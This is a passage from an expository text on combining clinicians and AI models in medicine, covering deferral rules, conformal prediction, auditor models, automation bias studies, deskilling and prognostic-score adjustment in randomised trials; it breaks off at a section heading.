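The 12 errors avoided in the second row all come from the easy scans. The expert is no better at hard scans than before, and if her error rate on them rises above 14%, the gain disappears. This could easily happen, because her 10% error rate comes from reading hard scans mixed with easy ones, and someone who reads only hard scans all day may tire or lose her sense of what a normal scan looks like. The hospital might accept 73 errors because the expert now reads 300 scans instead of 1,000, but it would be giving up some accuracy to save time.

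It is unsafe to assume that a person and a model together will outperform either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of recent experiments in many fields, found that combinations performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed the field and concluded that combinations do outperform either one alone, but they did not pool the studies' results.

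### Confidence thresholds and conformal prediction

The simplest deferral rule keeps a case if the model gives its most probable diagnosis a probability above some threshold, such as 90%, and sends the rest to a doctor. A well-calibrated model will then be wrong on fewer than 10% of the cases it keeps, but an overconfident one may be wrong on many more.

Conformal prediction doesn't require calibrated probabilities. It uses past cases to decide how many diagnoses the software must list for each patient:

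1. Developers take n patients whose diagnoses they know and whom the model did not train on.
2. For each patient, they subtract the probability that the model gave the true diagnosis from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They choose an error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

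With 99 past patients and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.8, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 5% for a blood clot gets a list of two, and the hospital might send her case to a doctor. If pneumonia had a probability of 90%, it would be the only diagnosis on the list, and the hospital could accept it without a doctor's review.

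The method comes with a guarantee:

P(the list contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds for any model, however opaque or inaccurate, although a bad model will produce long lists. It requires the new patient and the past patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. A new scanner or a change in which patients the hospital admits can break this assumption. If the known diagnoses are only radiologists' opinions, the guarantee applies to those opinions rather than to the disease itself.

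The guarantee is also an average over all patients, which is a serious weakness for deferral. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a list with one diagnosis and 400 get a list of every possible diagnosis. The long lists always contain the right answer, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the 600 short ones. Nearly 17% of the model's own decisions would then be wrong, and no doctor would review them. A hospital should therefore measure the error rate among the cases the model does not defer, both overall and for important groups of patients.

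### Learned deferral

A confidence threshold takes no account of how good the doctor is. A scan that is hard for the model may be even harder for her, and she may do better on some scans about which the model is confident, perhaps because she knows the patient's history. Mozannar and Sontag count the errors of the whole system:

L = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) × 1(r(x) = 1) ]

For a patient with data x and true diagnosis y, h(x) is the model's diagnosis and m is the expert's. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the model keeps it. Each 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over patients. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule is to defer when the expert's chance of being right about such a patient is at least as high as the model's highest probability for any diagnosis. If the model is 70%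 sure and the expert would be right 60% of the time, the model should keep the case. If the model is 90% sure and the expert would be right 95% of the time, the expert should take it.

One way to apply this rule is to train the model as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. But the first model may then use much of its limited capacity on cases that the expert will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag instead train one network with an extra output for "defer". For each case, its loss is:

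−log p(y) − 1(m = y) × log p(defer)

If the expert was wrong about a case, the second part of the loss is zero, and the network can reduce the loss only by learning the diagnosis. If she was right, the network can also reduce the loss by assigning a higher probability to deferral.

They tested this on five findings in CheXpert with a simulated radiologist. It was always right about X-rays that showed a support device, such as a pacemaker, and right 70% of the time about the others. The system's best AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than with two separately trained models. When the simulated radiologist was right 70% of the time on all X-rays, the advantage was at most 0.010. Learned deferral is therefore most useful when an expert's skill is uneven. A real radiologist's strengths would be harder to learn than a simple rule about devices, and to learn them developers would need her decisions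 on many cases with a known diagnosis.

Studies in this area often don't involve live experts. *DeferredSeg* (2026), which sends difficult parts of a medical image to experts to outline, used artificial outlines and outlines that clinicians had drawn earlier.

Deferral can also increase unfairness. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets were flagged in African-American English and in other English. The gap was 0.226 for the model and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when a confidence rule divided the tweets between the model and the expert. A hospital would have to check the combined system for such gaps, since checking the model and the doctors separately would not reveal them.

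### Deferral with a locked model

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a commercial product. Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) for this situation. It needs only the product's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. From these it estimates, for each score, whether the clinicians or the product would do better on this measure:

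λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system clears, and λ sets their relative importance. CoDoC defers to clinicians at the scores where they do better. Because a small dataset may contain few patients with the disease, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made little difference with large datasets but improved the results on an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

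In Britain, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The results below come from 25,856 women:

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

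CoDoC with double reading matched or beat ordinary double reading with a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. They also describe CoDoC with one reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. This version had slightly higher specificity than double reading but would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers, a trade-off many screening programmes would not accept.

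Deferring to clinicians adds little when a model is already much better than they are. The researchers tested CoDoC on tuberculosis with five commercial products that read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, using a genetic test of sputum as the reference. For three products, specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points with no meaningful loss of sensitivity. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that CoDoC did not improve on them. Even when the researchers tuned the deferral rule on the test data, which gives an unrealistically favourable result, they found almost no gain. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before it adopts a deferral rule based on confidence scores.

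All of these figures come from reanalysing old readings, and Google DeepMind (2023), announcing CoDoC, calls the medical settings hypothetical. The radiologists had read the images in the ordinary way, without knowing that a model might have decided some of them and passed on the rest. The study therefore cannot show whether their error rate would rise if they saw only the deferred cases. In the example of the 1,000 scans, that rise removes the gain.

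### Auditor models

In many hospitals the doctor decides every case and the model only advises. A second model, called an auditor, can then hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care. Another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. Three kinds of auditor looked for predictions that were probably wrong or highly uncertain. The table gives AUROCs, with the range across the three auditors in the last column:

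| Task | Model alone | Clinician alone | All advice shown | Poor advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At discharge, clinicians predicted better than the model, and by hiding its poor advice, auditors prevented most of the damage it would have done. But in Boston the clinicians did best with no model. At triage the model predicted better, and the auditors hid advice that would have helped. A hospital therefore needs to know whether its clinicians or its model predict better before it can tell whether an auditor is worth having.

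The clinicians' original decisions were real, but their responses to the model were simulated using rules. The simulated clinicians always accepted warnings about certain patients, such as those who were elderly or took many drugs, and accepted 20% of warnings about the others. They never accepted advice that a patient was less ill than they had thought. The comparison may also be unfair to clinicians at triage, because a patient who recovered thanks to an urgent triage score would count as a false alarm. Brown and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose a trial comparing full advice, audited advice and no advice.

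They also warn that withholding advice may mislead doctors. If doctors learn that an auditor removes bad predictions, they may trust the remaining ones too much, which would worsen automation bias. Doctors might also take the absence of a warning to mean that the patient is well. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gave clinicians cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and withheld some of the model's predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but the clinicians missed more diagnoses.

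## Whether clinicians catch the model's errors

When a model advises a doctor, her review protects patients only if she rejects its wrong advice and follows its correct advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means dismissing correct advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led one to reject it. It can also lead to omissions, as when a doctor misses a pneumonia because the software raised no alarm.

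### Measuring reliance

Average accuracy is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and is wrong about 20 of them. One doctor accepts everything the model suggests. Another judges each case and makes the right choice about the advice 80% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong:

| Doctor | Right advice kept | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | Correct decisions if the model errs on 40 patients |
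|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Judges each case | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 80 |

A study that reported only accuracy would rate the two doctors as equal, although the first catches no errors. The difference would show up only if the model got worse, for example after a distribution shift, which is when the hospital most needs its doctors to catch errors.

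When the advice is a number, such as a dose, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the clinician kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the model's. The weight measures how much she relied on the model, but not whether she should have. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), therefore count reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was further away.

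Under Nicolson and colleagues' definition, a clinician can over-rely on the model even when moving towards its estimate makes hers more accurate. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, a sonographer estimates 190 days, and the model estimates 215. If she changes her estimate to 200, she is exactly right, but this counts as over-reliance because the model's error was larger than hers. They acknowledge that they assess whether the move was justified, not whether it improved the estimate. A clinician who always follows an excellent model will also score well, so studies need to report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

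What clinicians say about their trust in a model is a poor guide to what they do, though it is easier to measure. In 2023 Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. Each doctor saw some cases without advice, some with doses that other doctors had prescribed, some with an AI suggestion, and some with an AI suggestion and an explanation. The AI suggestions changed the prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase their influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them.

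### What studies measure

Many studies of explanations nevertheless rely on self-reports. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, showed 12 cardiologists a system that explains its readings of heart tracings, and 11 of them (91.7%) reported increased trust. More trust is desirable only when the system is right.

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 studies that tested real explanation software on suitable users. They observe that most evaluations measure understanding, trust and performance. Performance can include catching errors only if the study shows participants some wrong advice, and some studies do not. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used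 only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation its authors acknowledge, so a doctor who accepted all the advice would have got a perfect score.

Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous, in its assessment, was an experiment that compared 118 people's understanding, trust and satisfaction under three kinds of explanation, but the participants were not medical experts. Another of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps.

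*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies that measured trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the result depended on the explanation. One of the ten, with 41 doctors and pharmacists who dealt with chemotherapy prescriptions, also looked at wrong advice. Explanations made the participants more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones, so measuring only trust would have made the explanations look successful.

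### Experiments with explanations

The clearest test of whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors is a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in JAMA. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians read some cases without a model, some with a fairly accurate model, and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations, shown as heat maps on the X-rays.

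| Advice | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Accurate model | 75.9% |
| Accurate model with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% |

The biased model reduced diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as the accurate model improved it. Heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could be due to chance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the researchers concluded clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI. These were online cases. A clinician at the bedside could have examined the patient or ordered another test, but would probably have had less time.

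Explanations can also make errors more persuasive. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians chose worse antidepressant treatments when a wrong prediction came with an explanation. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a supervisor could not have relied on them to flag doubtful cases. Experienced doctors may be less easily misled.

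How much an explanation helps may depend on what the clinician already knows. Rosenbacke describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors and 106 radiologists reviewed X-rays. Annotations on the images improved the non-radiologists' diagnoses but did not significantly help the radiologists. Similarly, when 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, a model raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

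Averages can hide large differences in how individual clinicians respond to a model's explanations. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images of its head. The clinicians first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of images from the training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second improvement was not significant. With the explanations, six clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%.

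The clinicians' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations, but with only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real predictor. Unlike in the intensive-care study, clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve, but a hospital cannot use opinions given afterwards to decide who should see explanations. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the changes.

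Participants in this study more often relied on the model too little than too much. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians who copied its estimates would have done better than the group did at any stage. With explanations, participants ignored better estimates more than twice as often as they followed worse ones. But sonographers are not trained to estimate age by eye, since they normally measure the head and consult a growth chart. They might have recognised the model's errors more easily in their usual work.

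### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models add to the problem because their advice is fluent and comes with reasons. Lack and colleagues argue that text laid out as step-by-step reasoning makes a system look like a thinker that can make judgements for people, but that people defer to it only if they also believe it knows more than they do.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial to measure automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians took part, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group's suggestions contained no errors, while the researchers had inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of participants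 consulted the suggestions.

In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group given flawed advice on three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If their scores on the three cases with sound advice were unaffected, they lost an average of 28 points on the other three.

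This loss may not show automation bias. Wrong information from any source tends to make decisions worse. A doctor who reads a false laboratory result will also diagnose less accurately, and nobody would call that automation bias. The comparison also combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, because one group had good advice and the other had some bad advice. Suppose doctors would score 78% with no advice, 85% with good advice and 71% with the flawed set. Half of the 14-point gap would be help that the second group never received. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot separate the two effects.

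A better design would have each doctor record a diagnosis before seeing any advice. Researchers would then randomly assign doctors to receive advice labeled as ChatGPT's, the same advice labeled as a human colleague's, or no advice. The advice would be right in some cases and wrong in others. If wrong advice lowered accuracy more under ChatGPT's name, doctors would be deferring more to ChatGPT than to a colleague. Comparing first and final diagnoses would show how often doctors abandoned a right answer, which is better evidence of automation bias than a low score from someone who never knew the answer. Warnings about AI might reduce this extra deference, but if doctors accept plausible errors from anyone, the hospital has to reduce the errors or make the advice easier to check.

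Experiments that vary the source of advice do not suggest that doctors generally defer to machines. Gaube and colleagues told some participants that annotations came from a human and others that they came from AI, and found no convincing evidence that doctors favoured or distrusted the algorithm. In the intensive-care study, AI suggestions had a statistically significant effect on prescriptions and other doctors' doses did not, but this alone does not show that the AI had a stronger influence.

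*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer-reviewed, found that doctors gave less weight to an AI tool than to an equally accurate conventional test. The researchers asked 372 Danish general practitioners to estimate the chance that a patient had a urinary tract infection before and after seeing a test result. For some doctors the result came from a dipstick, a familiar strip that changes colour in urine, and for others from a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers set the sensitivity of both at 80% and the specificity at 60%. The dipstick changed the doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average and the AI tool by 10.9, which is 41% less. About a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI tool, compared with 7% for the dipstick.

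The doctors also interpreted the AI result less well than the dipstick result. With these accuracy figures, a 50% risk should rise to 67% after a positive result and fall to 25% after a negative one, so the negative result should have more influence. Doctors recognised this with the dipstick but treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative. They were therefore more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

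The Danish experiment does not settle how to interpret Qazi's trial. It compared AI with a test, not a colleague, and the AI tool was new to the doctors while the dipstick was familiar. A one-word result also lacks the persuasive reasons that a language model supplies. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that doctors defer to advice just because it is labelled as AI. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model, which did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. The physicians with access apparently failed to benefit from good advice, either because they rejected it or because they did not know how to ask for it.

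Doctors can also count the same evidence twice. In a second stage, Huang and colleagues showed doctors the AI and dipstick results together and told some of them that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick into account. These doctors changed their estimates almost as much as those who believed the two results were independent. Suppose a patient's risk is 30% and a positive AI result raises it to 46%. If the doctor then treats a positive dipstick, which the AI has already used, as new evidence with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%, her estimate rises to 55%. Neither result is wrong, so a reviewer looking only for errors in the results would not notice the double counting.

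### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors might discover a model's errors by seeing what happens to their patients. Lack and colleagues point out that people do this with household machines. For example, someone whose washing machine repeatedly shows the wrong cycle length soon stops believing the display.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors catch a model's errors by having them treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat.

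The 105 doctors in this experiment gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. How reliable they thought the AI was did not predict how they treated patients.

The labels partly created the evidence that seemed to confirm them. Doctors treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A doctor who only counted recoveries in each group would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, she had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

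In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. The doctors still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 when the correct answer was zero. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public.

The doctors knew nothing about these patients except the label, and nobody had warned them that the labels might be experimental, so their initial trust was reasonable, but they failed to revise it. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human expert, so they cannot show that the AI's involvement mattered. Even so, hospitals should not expect doctors to find a model's errors through ordinary practice, where outcomes often arrive months later and patients differ in many other ways. A statistician who compares predictions with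 outcomes across the hospital is much more likely to find them.

### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on a model for years may become worse at doing the task herself, which researchers call deskilling. She would then be less able to recognise the model's errors or to manage when the software is unavailable.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval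 1.6 to 10.5).

This is what we would expect if doctors had come to depend on the highlighting. But the study was observational. The patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors may also have kept their skill but made less effort on examinations without AI, which would harm patients in the same way but be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign centres to work with or without the AI for several months, then test all the doctors without it.

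Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, which is some reason to suspect reduced attention. The risk for trainees is different, because they may never acquire the skill. The colonoscopy study cannot measure that risk, since its doctors had all learned to find adenomas before the AI was introduced.

Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites deskilling and distrust of algorithms as reasons why a doctor using a model can do worse than the model alone. Doctors who distrust the model need evidence that it works, while those who have lost skills need regular practice without it. This practice also shows the hospital how well its doctors currently perform alone.

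### Remedies

One remedy is to have clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the model's advice. Vinas and colleagues note that their experiments used the more common order, with the advice first. Agudo and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders by having members of the public judge criminal defendants. They found that wrong advice misled participants more when they saw it before making their own judgement.

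The results are less encouraging in a medical setting. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays differently if they recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it without making them better at judging advice.

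Whether such a change helps depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model errs on 5 of 100 patients. If recording a first answer leads doctors to catch one more of the five errors but also to reject three more of the 95 right answers, the hospital makes two more wrong decisions. If the model erred on 40 patients, the same increase in scepticism would probably be worthwhile. Recording a first answer also lets the hospital measure over-reliance and under-reliance in routine use.

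Another remedy is to show clinicians how uncertain the advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

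This is promising, but the trial probably overstates what the lights would achieve in a hospital. The ratings were an average from three other language models, which had a good chance of spotting errors that researchers had inserted by hand. ChatGPT's own errors are more likely to be ones that similar models share, in which case the light would be green when it should be red. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The higher score doesn't establish that the doctors became more critical either, since they may have followed the lights instead of the advice.

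Huang and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent double counting. Software could combine all the available test results into a single recommendation without showing them separately, or it could report only what the doctor does not already know. A single recommendation leaves the doctor less to misinterpret but also less to check. Reporting only new information keeps her involved, but she would need training to combine the model's result with her own evidence.

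Training clinicians on a particular model's known failures has been tested much less. General courses are not enough to prevent over-reliance, since all the physicians in Qazi's trial had taken one and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. The course may still have reduced over-reliance, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A specific warning, such as that a model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80, would be easier to act on because doctors would know which patients to look at again. But warnings can cover only failures already found, and developers who know of one can often correct the model or have it defer the affected patients to a doctor.

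## Predicted outcomes as covariates, entry criteria and replacement controls

If a doctor overlooks a model's error, her patient may get the wrong treatment. In a randomised trial, the harm from such an error depends on how the investigators use the prediction.

In a trial of a drug for Alzheimer's disease, the endpoint might be the number of points each participant loses over 18 months on a test of memory and thinking. A deep network trained on data from patients in earlier studies predicts how many points each participant would lose without the drug. This prediction is the participant's prognostic score. The investigators could use the scores to adjust the comparison between drug and placebo, to decide who enters the trial, or to replace the placebo group.

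### Adjustment for a prognostic score

People with Alzheimer's disease decline at very different rates, so random assignment may happen to put more of the slow decliners in one group. Covariate adjustment uses data from before treatment to correct for some of this imbalance. The statisticians fit a regression to the results:

Y = β₀ + τT + β₁S + ε

Y is the number of points a participant lost, T is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo, S is the prognostic score, and ε is the variation that remains unexplained. The treatment effect is τ, and the regression estimates it as:

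τ = (mean Y on drug − mean Y on placebo) − β₁ × (mean S on drug − mean S on placebo)

Suppose the drug group lost 4 points on average and the placebo group lost 5, so the drug seems to prevent 1 point of loss. But the network had predicted a loss of 4.6 points for the drug group and 5.2 for the placebo group, which suggests that the drug group would have done slightly better even without the drug. If β₁ is 0.5, the adjustment removes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points, and the estimated benefit falls to 0.7 points.

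This works even if the network's predictions are wrong. Participants are randomly assigned to the drug, so the two groups' average scores differ only by chance, and the correction is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. If the score is useless, β₁ will be close to zero and the correction will almost disappear. If the network predicts 3 points too many for everyone, both averages rise by 3 and the difference between them stays the same. The regression estimates β₁ from the same participants, which can leave a slight bias in a small trial, but the bias vanishes as the trial grows.

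Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, proved that the estimate is valid in large samples for any prognostic model. They also calculated how much a good model helps. If r is the correlation between score and outcome, the score accounts for a share r² of the variation between participants. The regression removes that share, so the variance of the estimated effect falls by about the factor 1 − r². The number of participants needed for a given precision falls by the same factor:

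| Correlation r | Variance compared with no adjustment | Participants needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 400 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 364 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 300 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 204 |

Because the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is squared, a mediocre model reduces the required sample size very little. Schuler and colleagues mention a rule of thumb among biostatisticians that a good prognostic model explains 10% to 30% of the variation in outcomes, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.32 to 0.55.

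These savings are relative to a trial with no adjustment. But statisticians can put age or the first test result into the same regression without a network, and the score helps only with what those covariates miss. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024), a review of ways to combine trials with older data, points out that if the outcome depends linearly on the covariates, the score adds nothing to ordinary adjustment.

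Schuler and colleagues showed this in simulated trials of 500 people, with a prognostic model trained on 10,000 simulated past patients. The table gives the average squared difference between the estimated and the true effect:

| Situation | No adjustment | Ordinary covariates | Covariates and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved relationship between covariates and outcome | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
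| Straight-line relationship | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Past data recorded a different outcome | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Past patients came from a different population | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

In the last row, distribution shift removed nearly all of the score's value, but the estimate was no worse than with ordinary adjustment.

### Inputs, locking and the analysis plan

The guarantee holds only if the score uses data from before treatment. Suppose the network also used a test taken three months into the trial, when the drug had already reduced patients' decline by 0.6 points. It would predict a slower decline for the drug group, and the regression would treat part of the drug's benefit as a difference that existed before treatment. Investigators can prevent this without understanding the network, by checking what its inputs are and when they were recorded.

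The network must also be a locked model. If its developers retrained it on the trial's outcomes, or tried ten networks and kept the one that made the drug look best, the risk of a type I error would rise above 5%. Schuler and colleagues assume that the past data and the trial data are independent, which rules out training the network on a patient who later joins the trial.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly recommends in *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) that companies specify the whole procedure before anyone compares outcomes between the groups. For a network, the plan should include how to fill in missing inputs, since a different method would give different scores.

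Schuler and colleagues show that when a trial puts more people on the drug than on placebo, adjusting for a score can make the estimate less precise, unless the regression allows the relationship between score and outcome to differ between the groups. The usual formula for the margin of error can also be wrong in such trials, and FDA recommends a more robust one.

### Odds ratios and hazard ratios

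Adjustment is more complicated when the outcome is a yes or no, such as death or recovery. Trials often summarise these outcomes with an odds ratio. The odds of recovery are the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering, and the odds ratio is the odds on the drug divided by the odds on placebo. FDA gives an example in which half of the patients carry a biological marker:

| Patients | Success on drug | Success on placebo | Odds ratio |
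|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 |
| Without the marker | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| All | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 |

The drug multiplies the odds of success by 8 in each half of the population but by 4.8 overall. This happens because odds ratios don't average the way differences do, not because of a flaw in the trial, and a larger trial would give the same figures. The difference in success rates is 46.7 percentage points with the marker and 21 without it, which averages to about 34, the same as the difference in all patients. Hazard ratios can behave like odds ratios.

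Adding a prognostic score to this kind of regression can therefore change what the trial estimates, because the result becomes an odds ratio for patients who have the same score. Two companies with different networks could get different odds ratios for the same drug in the same patients. If the networks are opaque, nobody could explain in clinical terms which patients each odds ratio compares.

FDA describes a way around this:

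1. Fit a logistic regression of the outcome on treatment and the covariates.
2. Use it to predict every participant's chance of success on the drug, including those who received placebo, and average these chances.
3. Predict every participant's chance of success on placebo, and average those.
4. Compare the two averages.

The comparison now refers to everyone in the trial, as in an unadjusted analysis, and the score affects only its precision. The FDA asks companies to state in advance whether they want to estimate the effect in the whole population or among similar patients. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) extends score adjustment to binary outcomes. The score is the predicted probability that the participant would have the event without the treatment.

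### What the score has saved so far

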